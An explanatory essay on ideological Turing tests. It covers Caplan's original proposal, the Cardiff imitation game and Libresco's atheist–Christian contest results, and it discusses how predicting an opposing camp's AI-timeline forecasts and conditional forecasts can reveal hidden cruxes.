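# Ideological Turing tests and predicting the other side's forecasts

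## What an ideological Turing test is

An ideological Turing test checks whether someone can state an opposing view well enough that people who hold it cannot tell the statement from one of their own. In a related exercise, forecasters in each camp predict the other camp's numerical forecasts. Both exercises let others check whether people understand the other side as well as they claim.

The test goes back to an interview, *Books that Inspired a Liberal Economist*, in which Sophie Roell asked Paul Krugman, the Nobel laureate and *New York Times* columnist, whether liberals were so sure they were right that they no longer paid much attention to conservative arguments. Krugman thought the fault lay with conservatives. He said that in his experience liberals can coherently explain what a conservative would say, because they listen, but fierce opponents of Keynesian economics (the school that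 wants governments to spend more in a slump) can't explain a Keynesian argument even roughly. He added that some conservatives, when asked what liberals want, will say that liberals want everybody on trains because trains make people more open to collectivism.

Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, replied on the blog Econlib on 20 June 2011. He quoted Krugman without the opening words, "In my experience with these things", and one reader complained that the cut made a personal impression look like a universal claim. Caplan doubted the claim but liked the standard behind it, and he proposed a way to test it. He would join five random liberals with social science PhDs in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would then take the same test with five libertarian PhDs, and libertarian readers would question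 them and vote.

Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman would. He reasoned that everyone who gets an economics doctorate from Princeton learns some Keynesian macroeconomics, but many never learn how libertarians differ from conservatives. He wanted contestants from the same field, because the novelist Ayn Rand's failure to explain Keynes would be no more informative than Krugman's failure to explain the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. He also made the separate claim that the ability to pass is some evidence about who is right.

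The proposal has no passing score. With six people in the room, voters who guess at random will name the impostor one time in six, so an impostor whom only a sixth of the voters name has blended in completely. Caplan's bet doesn't use that threshold and only compares two contestants, so the result also depends on the juries. An inattentive liberal jury would make Caplan look good regardless of what he knew.

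### What the test takes from Turing

The name comes from a game that Alan Turing described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator questions a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, mostly by telling the truth. Both type their answers so that their voices don't identify them. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

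Caplan's version keeps the written questions, the concealed identities and the comparison with genuine members of the group, but it also requires the judges to belong to the group being imitated. Turing let the interrogator be of either sex. When a machine is playing, the choice of judge hardly matters, because every judge is human and so belongs to the group that the machine imitates. The choice matters a great deal with political views. One reader commented under Caplan's post that a liberal posing as a conservative could probably fool other liberals far more easily than he could fool conservatives. A liberal jury shares the impostor's idea of what conservatives are like, so it will accept a performance that matches the stereotype.

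Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff, turned the parlour game into a research method with the same rule. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods*, recruit both the judge and the genuine player from the group that the pretender imitates. The judge also invents the questions, since an outsider would not know what to ask, and the researchers encourage questions about experiences that judges believe only their own group has.

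Popular definitions are looser about who judges. In *Intellectual Turing Test*, which announces a round on social justice for a blog's readers, ozymandias (2016) makes the opponent the judge, as Caplan did. The entry *Ideological Turing Tests* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, says the judges are "outside observers", but then quotes Caplan's chat room example, where the voters are insiders.

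### Four tasks under one name

The label now covers several tasks, and someone who does well at one may do badly at another. Some researchers use it for an intervention rather than a measurement. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) assigned participants to defend their own position or the opposite one, in debate or in writing, to try to reduce hostility towards opponents. The tasks that measure how well people understand the other side differ in who judges and what counts as a pass.

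**Live imitation** is Caplan's chat room and the Cardiff game. Holders of the view ask questions, read the answers and say who is the impostor. A basic Cardiff game takes about an hour and six to eight questions. Collins and colleagues then compute a pass rate over many games:

pass rate = 1 − (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses

"All guesses" includes the "don't knows". Suppose judges read 200 dialogues, spot the impostor in 120, pick the wrong person in 60 and answer "don't know" for 20. The pass rate is 1 − (120 − 60)/200, or 70%. It is 100% if judges are right as often as they are wrong, and 0% if they get every dialogue right. Live questioning is the hardest of the tasks to fake, because the impostor cannot choose the topic.

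**Anonymous written entries** can replace the conversation. The atheist blogger Leah Libresco set up a test on religion in 2011. As The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, described it, fifteen people each answered four questions as an atheist and four as a Christian, so everyone wrote one honest set and one false one. Readers then voted on which were real. On the natural reading, an impostor passes by getting about as many "real" votes as people who actually hold the view. The entries have to be anonymous because readers who know the writer's views may judge the writing more skeptically. Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, tried writing as a liberal under his own name, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he fairly objected that this was not a true Turing test, since his readers knew his real views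 and were on guard.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, replaced the vote with a rating in a laboratory version of the test. They asked British participants for three reasons that someone on the other side "might give" for their view on veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit. People who held that view then rated how far they agreed with each reason on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had written it. A reason passes the absolute criterion if a holder marks it "agree" or "strongly agree". It passes the relative criterion if its rating is at least as high as the average, rounded to the nearest point, for reasons that genuine holders wrote. The relative criterion is needed because members of a group do not always agree with each other's arguments. Non-vegans gave fellow non-vegans' reasons an average rating of 4.49, well short of "agree".

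Agreeing with a reason is different from believing that a vegan wrote it. A vegan can strongly agree with a reason that no vegan would have thought to offer, so an impostor's entry can pass on the rating scale but fail a vote on whether its author is vegan.

**Summarising a view until its holder accepts the summary** involves no deception, because the holder knows who wrote it. Brand and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's rule that debaters should restate a target's position so well that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way". A holder who rejects a summary also corrects it, so the writer learns what was wrong. However, the holder is the only judge and has social reasons to say yes. Under Dennett's wording, a summary could also pass even if it improves on what the holder thought.

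**Predicting the other side's answers** requires no written argument. Andy Matuschak's *Ideological Turing test* applies the name to this task, in which each party fills in a survey and then guesses how the other party filled it in. Matuschak credits the format to Caplan, whose post contains no survey. The score, which replaces a judge's verdict, is the distance between the guess and the answers that holders of the view gave. No obvious threshold makes a guess good enough, so results are usually reported as an error or as a comparison with other guessers. When the answers are probabilities or dates, this is the forecasters' version of the exercise. It tests whether someone knows what opponents conclude, which a person can know without understanding why they conclude it.

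### Why a good steelman can fail

A steelman is the strongest case one can build for a view, whether or not its holders would recognise it. Brand and colleagues mention steelmanning alongside Dennett's rule, as though the two were much the same. Rob Bensinger (2022) distinguishes them in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*. He argues that what another person believes is a question of fact, and that someone who replaces a bad argument with a better one has stopped trying to answer it. The replacement also hides mistakes, because the weak step the person actually relies on is no longer discussed.

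Bensinger collects complaints from people whose arguments have been steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, found that steelmen of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, thought that when the original argument is good, the steelman is usually weaker. The one exception he allowed was saying "on my assumptions, the most plausible thing near your claim is this", which is useful because it tells the other person what the speaker's assumptions are.

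Bensinger still calls steelmanning a useful niche skill. *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, a reply from January 2024, reverses his ranking. The reversal has some merit when the question is whether a claim is true, because the best argument for the claim then matters more than the one its holders use. Their own argument matters more for understanding why two people disagree.

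Caplan voted in Libresco's contest and wrote on Econlib (2011) that he treated dwelling on the Problem of Evil (how a good and all-powerful God could permit suffering) as a strong sign of a fake atheist. He reasoned that the argument probably troubles Christians a great deal, but he had rarely heard atheists make much of it. He claimed no more than 80% confidence in any of his guesses. Even so, his reasoning shows how an impostor can give himself away by choosing the argument that troubles him most.

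The same slip could happen in a dispute about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Suppose a forecaster who expects it within a decade has to write as someone who expects it late in the century. She picks the objection that worries her most, that chip factories and power stations cannot grow fast enough, and argues it well, with figures. The people she is imitating may think chips are a side issue and that even very capable systems will take decades to change the economy, because hospitals, firms and regulators adapt slowly. They would vote her out because none of them relies on her argument, even though it is a good one.

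It is less settled how much an impostor must also sound like the other side. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2011) that he would most likely be unmasked by questions about current events, political moods he could not fake, and a subculture's current vocabulary, or by requests for arguments, because he would get carried away and forget what real liberals take for granted. One reader objected that this went beyond the test's original purpose, which was to see whether people can articulate an opponent's beliefs. Bensinger sides with the reader. He wants a correct account of beliefs and reasoning and does not care about jargon. Brand and colleagues partly removed differences in style by putting every entry into the first person and cutting the sneers before anyone rated it. What people take for granted is part of their view, so it is harder to set aside as a matter of style.

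Bensinger objects to the word "charity" in argument because it conflates being friendly with having accurate beliefs about other people. Someone can be courteous to an opponent while completely misunderstanding their position. An accurate summary can also be unwelcome, for instance when it includes the opponent's less plausible beliefs.

### Cruxes, medians and conditional forecasts

AI forecasters took up these exercises because people still disagreed widely, after long debates, about when transformative AI will come and how dangerous it will be. The events that would settle the dispute may be decades away, but participants can check their guesses about an opponent's views the same day.

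They hope to find a crux, which is a belief that, if changed, would also change the person's view on the disputed question. In the timelines example, the speed at which institutions adapt is a crux for the late camp. The supply of chips is not, so proving that chips will be plentiful would not change anyone's mind in that camp. If neither camp has noticed that they disagree about institutions, that belief is an unidentified crux.

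The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five forecasters date transformative AI to 2029, 2031, 2034, 2050 and 2090, the median is 2034, while the ordinary average is about 2047 because one very late answer raises it. Researchers who ask one camp to predict another's forecasts usually ask for the other camp's median, so that a single extreme member doesn't determine whose predictions count as accurate.

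A conditional forecast is the probability a person gives to an event, assuming that another event has happened. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 20%. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that, before 2030, AI systems will do a full year of useful AI research without human help. If that happens, her forecast rises to 60%, and if it doesn't, her forecast falls to 10%. These figures are consistent, since a fifth of 60 plus four fifths of 10 is 20. The milestone is clearly a crux for her. An opponent who predicts her 20% exactly but guesses that the milestone would raise it only to 25% has missed how much her forecast depends on the milestone.

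## What passing or failing can show about hidden cruxes

When a forecaster can't reproduce the other camp's view, it is tempting to conclude that the two camps have a crux that nobody has named. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Someone who knew all of the other side's reasons, and how much weight each one carries, could reproduce its conclusion.
2. This person cannot reproduce it.
3. So this person does not know some reason or some weight.
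4. If that reason or weight drives the disagreement, it is an unidentified crux.

The third line follows from the first two, but the fourth depends on unstated assumptions. The other side may have published the missing reason years ago, in which case one person hasn't read it and there is nothing new to discover. The missing reason may also have no effect on the forecast. A forecaster can mention a dozen considerations but change her forecast for only two of them.

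The first two lines can also be false. The first is false if the other side's conclusion doesn't follow from its reasons, or if the other side has no single conclusion. The second may be false because a researcher observes only that someone did not reproduce a view on one occasion, which doesn't show that they couldn't.

### Other reasons why people fail

Some impostors know the other side's arguments but don't sound like the other side. Ilya Somin, whose imitation of a liberal convinced few readers, wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that he had used little of the aggressive rhetoric readers expected. A former socialist commented on Caplan's original Econlib post that he could still articulate socialist arguments but would have trouble selling them, because he no longer believed them. If style is the problem, the impostor should lose a vote on the unedited text but do well once an editor has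 evened out the wording, as Brand and colleagues did. He should also have no special trouble predicting the other side's forecasts.

Different definitions cause failures that look much more like a real disagreement. Sabien's *Double Crux* retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but he then discovered that they meant probabilities ranging from 20% to 80%. When a definition is the cause, the guesser's errors should appear on every question that uses the disputed term and disappear once both sides answer the same carefully worded question.

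Low effort should produce scattered errors or stereotyped guesses, and accuracy should improve if the researcher pays for it or allows more time. Lack of exposure can also cause failure, but it should affect one side more than the other. One of Caplan's readers, an American Jew, was sure he could pass as a Christian far more easily than his Christian friends could pass as Jews, because he thought minorities can't avoid learning what the majority thinks. In *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy* (2020), the philosopher Michael Hannon cites Diana Mutz's finding that the most politically active citizens rarely talk to people who disagree with them. They also tend to be worse at explaining the reasons for opposing views, though they could learn those reasons by asking someone who holds them.

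Sometimes a predictor fails because the view itself is incoherent. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI companies will keep building larger models, a 60% chance that human-level AI will arrive by 2035 if they do, and a 10% chance that it will arrive by 2035 at all. Her first two numbers already imply at least 24%, so nobody could derive her 10% from her reasons, however well they knew them. People who hold an incoherent view should give answers that don't fit together and may change when someone repeats the question. They should also have trouble predicting one another's answers. According to an article in UnHerd, a British opinion site, it is easy to find people who don't understand their own side's arguments, let alone their opponents'. Researchers therefore need to know how well members of a camp predict one another before they can call an outsider's score bad.

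The same comparison helps when a camp is divided. Suppose five forecasters in a camp answer 2% and the other five answer 40%. Their median is 21%, which none of them believes. An outsider who understood the first five perfectly would predict 2% and score poorly. If division explains the poor score, the camp's answers should be widely spread, and its own members should predict the median about as badly as outsiders do.

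A person may also fail on purpose. In *field turing tests* (2013), a blogger admits to describing libertarianism in ways libertarians dislike, such as calling the phrase "liberty movement" pure euphemism, but hopes it is clear that this is a personal interpretation and not what libertarians think they believe. Such a person should be able to give the libertarians' own version if asked.

Unlike these other causes, a hidden crux should produce an error that persists even when the guesser shares the other side's definitions, makes a fair effort and has worked through a reading list. The error should be concentrated in one part of the other side's reasoning, on which members of that side largely agree with each other. Once someone tells the guesser what she was missing, she should be able to work out the other side's conclusion, and probably its answers to related questions too.

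### The right number for the wrong reasons

Passing the test can also mislead. For example, two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

Ben thinks there is a 40% chance that scaling continues, meaning that companies can keep making models larger and training them with more computing power. He gives AGI by 2035 a 25% chance if scaling continues and no chance if it stops, so his overall forecast is 40% × 25% = 10%.

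Ana's own forecast is 64%. She thinks scaling has an 80% chance of continuing and that, if it does, there is an 80% chance AGI will follow. When a researcher asks her to predict Ben's forecast, she correctly says 10%. But it hasn't occurred to her that anyone would doubt the second step, so she assumes Ben gives scaling only a 12.5% chance of continuing, because 12.5% × 80% is also 10%.

Ana's forecast is 6.4 times Ben's, and she attributes the whole gap to scaling, since her 80% is 6.4 times the 12.5% she thinks he assigns to it. Their difference over scaling actually accounts for a factor of 2 (80% against 40%), and their difference over whether scaling leads to AGI accounts for the remaining factor of 3.2 (80% against 25%).

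The mistake would spoil their debate. Ana would bring evidence about chip factories and power stations. Even if it made Ben certain that scaling would continue, his forecast would rise only to 25%. She would expect 80%, and might well decide he was being stubborn.

The researcher then exposes the error by asking Ana what Ben would forecast if he knew that scaling would continue. Ana says 80%, but Ben's own answer is 25%. Whether larger models are enough is a crux for Ben, because adopting Ana's view on that question alone would raise his forecast from 10% to 32%. Ana had missed this crux because she thought she and Ben already agreed about it.

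The arithmetic explains why the headline number couldn't reveal this. Write S for "scaling continues". Then:

P(AGI) = P(S) × P(AGI if S) + P(not S) × P(AGI if not S)

The right-hand side contains three beliefs: the chance of scaling and the two conditional forecasts. Ana could guess the total correctly while knowing almost nothing about those beliefs. Even if Ben thinks AGI has no chance without scaling, he could give scaling any probability from 10% to 100% and still arrive at 10% for AGI. Forecasters also publish their headline numbers, so Ana could have got Ben's from a podcast. Predicting his conditional forecast is therefore a better test of her understanding than predicting his headline number.

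Its usefulness still depends on which condition the researcher chooses. If nobody thinks to ask about scaling, Ana's mistake stays hidden. The answer also doesn't show the reason behind it. Ben's 25% might reflect a belief that models need a new way of learning from experience, or that useful training data will run out, and someone has to ask him which.

Differing definitions can cause the opposite problem, a failure with no crux behind it. Ana predicts that a third forecaster, Carl, will give AGI by 2035 a 64% chance, as she does. Carl gives it 10%. Ana counts software that can do most office work as AGI, while Carl also requires the system to control robots that can nurse patients and put up buildings. When the researcher shows each of them both definitions, they both assign 64% to Ana's event and 10% to Carl's, so their forecasts agree.

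Conditional questions wouldn't have prevented Ana's error. If the researcher had asked her to predict Carl's forecast on the assumption that scaling continues, her answer would still have been far too high, because she and Carl define "AGI" differently. Researchers need to settle definitions before they ask conditional questions.

### Double crux

Ana could also have asked Ben directly what would change his mind. Double crux, which the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) developed for workshops on reasoning, is a structured way of doing that. Two people who disagree about a claim look for a second claim that they also disagree about and that is a crux for both of them.

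CFAR's example is a dispute over school uniforms. The supporter believes that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes, and the opponent thinks this is nonsense. If changing their minds about that claim would also change their minds about uniforms, the claim is a double crux. They still disagree, but they agree on what would settle the dispute, and research might settle it.

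CFAR presents this as an alternative to guessing. In an ordinary argument, people spend much of their effort working out which beliefs their opponent's position depends on, and the opponent has an incentive to hide them. Each person knows their own beliefs best, so it is quicker for both to state them. An ideological Turing test makes people guess, which is slower but catches mistaken assumptions that asking can miss. Ana had no reason to ask Ben about the second step, since she thought she knew his answer.

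A double crux conversation starts with restating the other person's view. In *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, Eli Tyre, who has taught the method for CFAR, describes four moves for a facilitator. In Tyre's deliberately silly example, Barbra thinks nobody should drink tea, and Alex loves it. The facilitator first restates Barbra's point, that tea causes cancer, and checks that she accepts the wording. He then asks whether she would be fine with tea if it didn't cause cancer, and she would. Alex doesn't believe that tea causes cancer, so the facilitator asks whether he would turn against tea if he learned that it did. He would, so whether tea causes cancer is a double crux for them.

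In real conversations the first move takes much longer, because people tend to talk around their point for many paragraphs. The facilitator has to find a short statement that the speaker enthusiastically accepts and that leaves out nothing important. An accurate restatement doesn't find the crux, but if the restatement is wrong, the later questions are useless because they are about a belief the speaker doesn't hold. Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours and says that most of the time goes to translating between people and to moments when someone becomes defensive.

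Sabien describes success as agreement on if-then statements, which for forecasters means roughly the same conditional forecasts. Ana and Ben don't yet agree in this way. Both think scaling matters, but Ana gives AGI an 80% chance if scaling continues, and Ben gives it 25%. Sabien expects this to happen often and advises people to look again for a further belief underlying the disagreement.

Some views have no single crux. CFAR describes a person with eight supporting beliefs, any five of which would be enough to sustain her view. Refuting as many as three of them would not change her mind. If a researcher asked her for conditional forecasts one condition at a time, it would look as if no evidence could change her view. The researcher would have to vary several conditions together to see what her view depends on.

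A belief can also pass the test for a crux without being anyone's reason for their view. A commenter on Tyre's post noted that changing your mind about one belief can shake another because the first was your reason for the second, followed from it, or came from the same source. Suppose someone expects AGI soon because of what she has seen models do, and concludes that chip companies will make huge profits. If their profits collapsed, she might think AGI soon was less likely, even though profits were never her reason for expecting it. Her conditional forecast would show the shift but not the reason for it. Another participant tried the method on whether advertising is bad overall and found a crux about how bad its negative effects are, which mostly restated the question.

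The method also requires people to imagine being wrong, and many won't. If a forecaster answers "but that won't happen" to every condition, a researcher has no forecasts to compare. One commenter expected that someone asked to suppose that vaccines cause autism would simply insist that they don't. Another suggested that anyone who thinks only unreasonable people do this should take an example about tea and cancer and substitute AGI and existential risk.

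It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from cruxes. Sabien says that the technique has "yet to receive formal study". In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, Tyre estimates that about 60% of the technique's power comes from making claims specific. This is an instructor's rough impression, but it fits the case of Ana and Carl, who needed only a definition. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of CFAR's essay *Double crux* suspected that the method may work mainly because it gives people something to do other than try to win.

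### Passing without understanding

The LessWrong entry on the test calls passing a sign that someone understands an ideology "on a deep level". The economist Noah Smith disputed this in 2014, arguing that an ideology has a limited stock of questions and answers, so an impostor can memorise them. He drew on the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook.

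Smith's example was Austrian economics, a school that builds its theory on the axiom that humans act. He copied an argument for the axiom from a website run by the school's followers and said it made no sense to him. He still thought that if he reworded it, he might do better on the test than a sincere follower who had studied the website less carefully. He also cited Alan Sokal, the physicist who got a nonsensical article published in a cultural studies journal. One reader replied that the editors had said they wanted the article because a physicist had written it, in which case Sokal hadn't passed as a cultural studies scholar.

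Smith also complained that a proper test needs anonymity, several genuine believers, and someone independent to certify that they are genuine, which hardly anyone arranges. He thought that "you couldn't pass an ideological Turing test" had therefore become a way of insisting that opponents adopt one's own vocabulary and premises. He also asked what it would mean to understand something incoherent. Adam Gurri replied by defending the spirit of the test. Smith accepted all of Gurri's points, explained that he tends to take such ideas literally, and agreed that people should try to understand their opponents.

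Smith is right that memorising helps with predictable questions, but it helps much less with questions nobody has asked before. Someone who had memorised Ben's essays could explain why he doubts that AGI will come soon, but she would have nothing to recite if a judge asked what Ben would forecast after a company automated half of its own research.

Hannon's account of understanding helps explain the difference. He argues that understanding someone means re-enacting their thinking. We set aside our own beliefs and desires, imagine having theirs, and see why their choice looked sensible. If I know that you want bread and that you believe Waitrose is the best shop nearby, I can see why you went there. Hannon adds that we must be able to see the other person's goal as good from their point of view. Smith's impostor does none of this. Hannon therefore treats Caplan's test as a useful heuristic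 and "not a perfect criterion". A forecaster who can re-enact Ben's reasoning can work out his answer to a new question, as well as repeat his old ones.

Even that may miss a crux, because people don't always know why they believe what they do. Hannon concedes that someone may be rationalising and have deeper motives that introspection doesn't reach. An impostor could then pass by reproducing every reason the believer gives, without either of them knowing the real crux. Double crux has the same weakness, since it relies on people's reports about themselves. Sabien mentions one way such a motive can come to light, in which someone who favours dress codes because he thinks they reduce distraction sees clear evidence that they don't, still wants dress codes, and so discovers that he had another reason.

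The LessWrong post *On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)* proposes a much harder test that would rule out bluffing. The impostor must avoid rhetorical tricks, such as leaving out relevant information, and must not make the other side look irrational. The performance must hold up through very long debates with experts who question the impostor closely, and against every argument the impostor would use for their own position. The post claims that anyone with a knockdown argument against the other side would fail, because they would have to answer it in character and couldn't. If the two sides merely start from different assumptions, the same is true of anyone with a knockdown argument for preferring their own assumptions.

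A commenter accepted that reasoning but objected to the post's apparent implication that nobody is ever plainly wrong. Some people would abandon their position if they heard the evidence against it. Others can't answer an opposing argument without looking irrational. In either case, the impostor fails the harder test because there are no good answers to imitate, not because he has misunderstood anything.

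The commenter is right, which makes failing the test weaker evidence of a hidden crux. If Ben's camp has no answer to one of Ana's arguments, her failure to supply one doesn't show that she has missed anything. Caplan explained a failure of his own this way in *An ITT I Cannot Pass*. He wrote that he couldn't pass the test for a column by Smith, which said that "free-market dogma" was under increasing attack, and he blamed the column's claims rather than his own understanding of them.

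Anyone who fails an ideological Turing test can conveniently explain the failure by saying that the other side's view makes no sense. Hannon, following the philosopher Olivia Bailey, warns that people tend to think this about views they can't make sense of, although the limitation may be in their own imagination. A tester can check by asking several people who hold the view the same difficult question. If they independently give the same sensible answer, there was an answer that the person who failed didn't know.

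### Whether informed disagreement counts against a view

Caplan's 2011 post also claimed that a position is less likely to be correct if someone can explain it correctly and still disagree with it. The position is more likely to be correct, he wrote, if being able to explain it leads people almost automatically to accept it. His example was free trade. He called this an imperfect criterion, "especially for highly idiosyncratic views".

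The claim is plausible. Suppose that 60% of the people who can explain a false position reject it, compared with 40% of those who can explain a true one. Someone who thought a position 50% likely to be true should lower that to 40% after learning that one person who can explain it rejects it. But Caplan gives no reason to think the two rates differ by that much, and further rejections add less evidence if the people all had the same teachers.

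Test results also depend on who has learned to explain a view. Some of Caplan's readers said they had been socialists or liberals before they became libertarians, so they could explain their old views. They are informed critics, but they are also the people who stopped finding the arguments for those views convincing. People who kept those views aren't among the critics, however well they understand the alternatives. Some views are also harder to imitate than others. Someone who believes in alien visitors can impersonate a sceptic by saying there is no good evidence, but a sceptic would have to learn a whole body of lore to impersonate a believer.

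Caplan's rule is least helpful when understanding is mutual. If Ana and Ben each learn to explain the other's reasoning and neither changes their forecast, the rule counts against both. It would also count against both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, where good summaries of the other side did not lead to agreement. Two sides could both be wrong, since the right probability could lie between their forecasts, but the rule gives neither a reason to think the error is the other's rather than its own.

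The economist David Friedman drew a more modest lesson in the comments under Caplan's post. In 1964, when he was a Harvard undergraduate, a stranger asked him how he could support Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president. On issue after issue, Friedman gave an argument that the stranger had clearly never heard and couldn't immediately rebut. The stranger then asked, tentatively, whether Friedman was defending Goldwater as a joke. Friedman concluded that people who can't argue the other side about as well as its supporters shouldn't be too confident that they are right. This holds even if Goldwater was wrong about everything. The stranger had rejected Goldwater without hearing these arguments, just as Ana had settled on 64% without considering Ben's doubt about whether larger models are enough.

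## Public contests and a controlled experiment in imitation

Krugman never took up Caplan's challenge, as Leah Libresco recalls in *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, but other people began trying the test within days. Econlib (2011) links to two attempts, one in which Brad DeLong, a liberal economist, laid out the reasoning of a follower of Nozick, and one in which Caplan wrote as a conservative.

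Both men signed their entries, as Somin did. Nobody counted votes, and the comments on Caplan's entry were mixed. One reader told him he had succeeded, while another thought his passage on illegal drugs sounded more like a left-leaning moderate than a conservative.

DeLong got a more useful reply. He had set out the argument in 14 steps, and one reader objected that Nozick never makes the claims in eight of them, or in half of a ninth. Such a list identifies the beliefs the imitator has wrong, which a vote can't do. But it is evidence of DeLong's understanding only if he was trying to get the argument right, and another reader was sure he was just making fun of libertarians.

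### Libresco's contests between atheists and Christians

Libresco first proposed a one-on-one contest, and Econlib (2011) relayed her call for a Christian blogger to compete against her and for people to judge. By July she had fifteen contestants: eight Christians, six atheists and one, Alex, whom she labelled "Atheist Christian". Each wrote one entry as an atheist and one as a Christian, and readers rated every entry as atheist, lean atheist, lean Christian or Christian.

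She posted the results on Patheos, a site that hosts blogs on religion. In the atheist round, 1,133 atheists and 123 Christians voted, and the three entries that atheists found most convincing were all by Christians. Kat convinced 94% of the atheist voters, an anonymous Christian 87% and Chris 80%. Libresco was the most convincing real atheist, at 71%. Most atheist voters rejected two of the Christians, Lorilyn (28% convinced) and Nathan (25%), but most also rejected two real atheists, Charles (42%) and Michael (36%).

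Far fewer people voted in the other round. Patheos' *Christian Round Winners* lists 93 Christian and 85 atheist voters. Kat came first again, this time as herself, and Libresco came second by convincing 78% of the Christians that she was one of them. The Christians caught two atheists, Peter and Michael, who convinced only 23% and 27% of them. Michael had also failed to convince most voters that he was an atheist. The Christians also disbelieved a real Christian, Jeannine, who convinced only 30% of them, though she had convinced 61% of the atheists that she was an atheist.

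The table averages Libresco's percentages, leaving out Alex. "Believed" means that more than half of the voters thought the writer really held the view.

| 2011 round | Voters | Genuine entries: average vote | Impostors: average vote | Genuine entries believed | Impostors believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheist | 1,133 atheists | 56.3% | 61.5% | 4 of 6 | 5 of 8 |
| Christian | 93 Christians | 58.5% | 49.3% | 7 of 8 | 3 of 6 |
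| Christian | 85 atheists | 52.9% | 55.2% | 5 of 8 | 3 of 6 |

If Libresco had reported only that five of eight Christians passed as atheists, it would sound as though Christians understand atheists well. But voters who believed everything would pass every impostor, and very suspicious voters would fail every impostor along with every real atheist. The pass rate therefore depends on how trusting the voters are, and the score for genuine entries is needed to correct for that. In the atheist round, the voters actually believed the impostors slightly more often than the real thing, so on average they couldn't tell the two apart. (The Cardiff game builds in the correction, because its judges always compare an impostor with a genuine player.)

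Christian voters did a bit better, and believed real Christians about nine points more often than atheists posing as Christians. I wouldn't make much of either gap, because there are only fourteen writers and their individual scores run from 23% to 94%. More voters would not have fixed this, because the scores depend so heavily on the writer.

The last row of the table shows why the choice of jury matters. When atheists judged the Christian round, they believed fellow atheists more often than they believed real Christians. Libresco noticed that the entries these judges accepted came either from atheists or from somewhat liberal-sounding Christians, such as Lorilyn, who had suggested that other denominations might offer different paths to truth. The gap is only two points, but it is consistent with the worry that outsiders believe entries that match their own idea of the group.

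Libresco ran the contest again in 2012 and 2013. Real Christians took the top three places in the 2012 Christian round, convincing 85% to 88% of Christian voters, according to Patheos' *Christian Round Winners [Turing 2012]* (2012). Two atheists also convinced a majority, with 68% and 60%, while the next atheist convinced 38%. Those two imitations look successful if convincing a majority counts as passing, but they were noticeably less convincing than the leading Christians' entries.

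According to Patheos' *Christian Round Winners [Turing 2013]* (2013), the 2013 Christian round had twelve entries. Libresco now ranked them by the share of voters who chose the top rating, "very likely". Three real Christians again led, with 77%, 58% and 43%, followed by three atheists with 33%, 32% and 29%.

Atheist voters had more trouble that year. Patheos' *Atheist Round Winners [Turing 2013]* (2013) reports that two Catholics, Gilbert and Brendan Hodge, beat all five real atheists, with 74% and 70% of atheist voters thinking they were probably atheists. Only six of the eleven entries convinced a majority, and two of those were the Catholics', so at least one real atheist must have failed to.

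The contests can't show whether Christians understand atheists better than atheists understand Christians, or whether atheism is easier to imitate because an impostor has less doctrine to get wrong.

### When genuine believers fail

Only 35% of Christian voters believed the 2012 entry by Christian H., who was a Christian, and fewer than half believed the 2013 entry. Atheists liked the 2013 entry, and more of them wanted to have coffee with Christian H. than with anyone else. If an atheist had written those entries, the scores would have looked like proof that the atheist didn't understand Christianity. Libresco wondered whether some Christians scored badly in 2012 because her Christian readers tended to be fairly conservative.

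This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the test to find hidden cruxes. An impostor may fail because he missed something the other side believes, or because he accurately described a minority of the other side. The vote looks the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an organiser would need to know how real members of that minority score, and ask voters what gave the impostor away.

Taking part can also make genuine believers less convincing. A Catholic contestant wrote on Patheos that she disliked both of her answers and had found it very hard to write about subjects so important to her without her usual examples and language. Those would probably have helped readers recognise a real Catholic, but they might also have identified her.

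### Who enters and who votes

Everyone in these contests volunteered, and people who enjoy explaining views they reject are more likely to enter. Caplan found the 2011 answers "amazingly credible" when he voted on Econlib, and suspected that Libresco was drawing heavily on "ultra-sophisticated Ivy League Christians". The results show what keen and practised writers can do, but we can't infer from them how well the average Christian or atheist would do.

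The voters were self-selected. In Patheos' *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2012), Libresco explained that turnout in each round depended mainly on how many atheist or Christian bloggers promoted the contest. In 2011 she was lucky that Andrew Sullivan, a widely read political blogger, linked to it. That year she put all the entries into one survey, which was a lot of work for readers. In 2012 she gave each entry its own survey, but many voters got tired and stopped partway, so different groups of voters judged different entries. She wanted to show the entries in random order but didn't think it was practical. She also hoped to replace the essays with chat logs, which would have been closer to Caplan's proposal.

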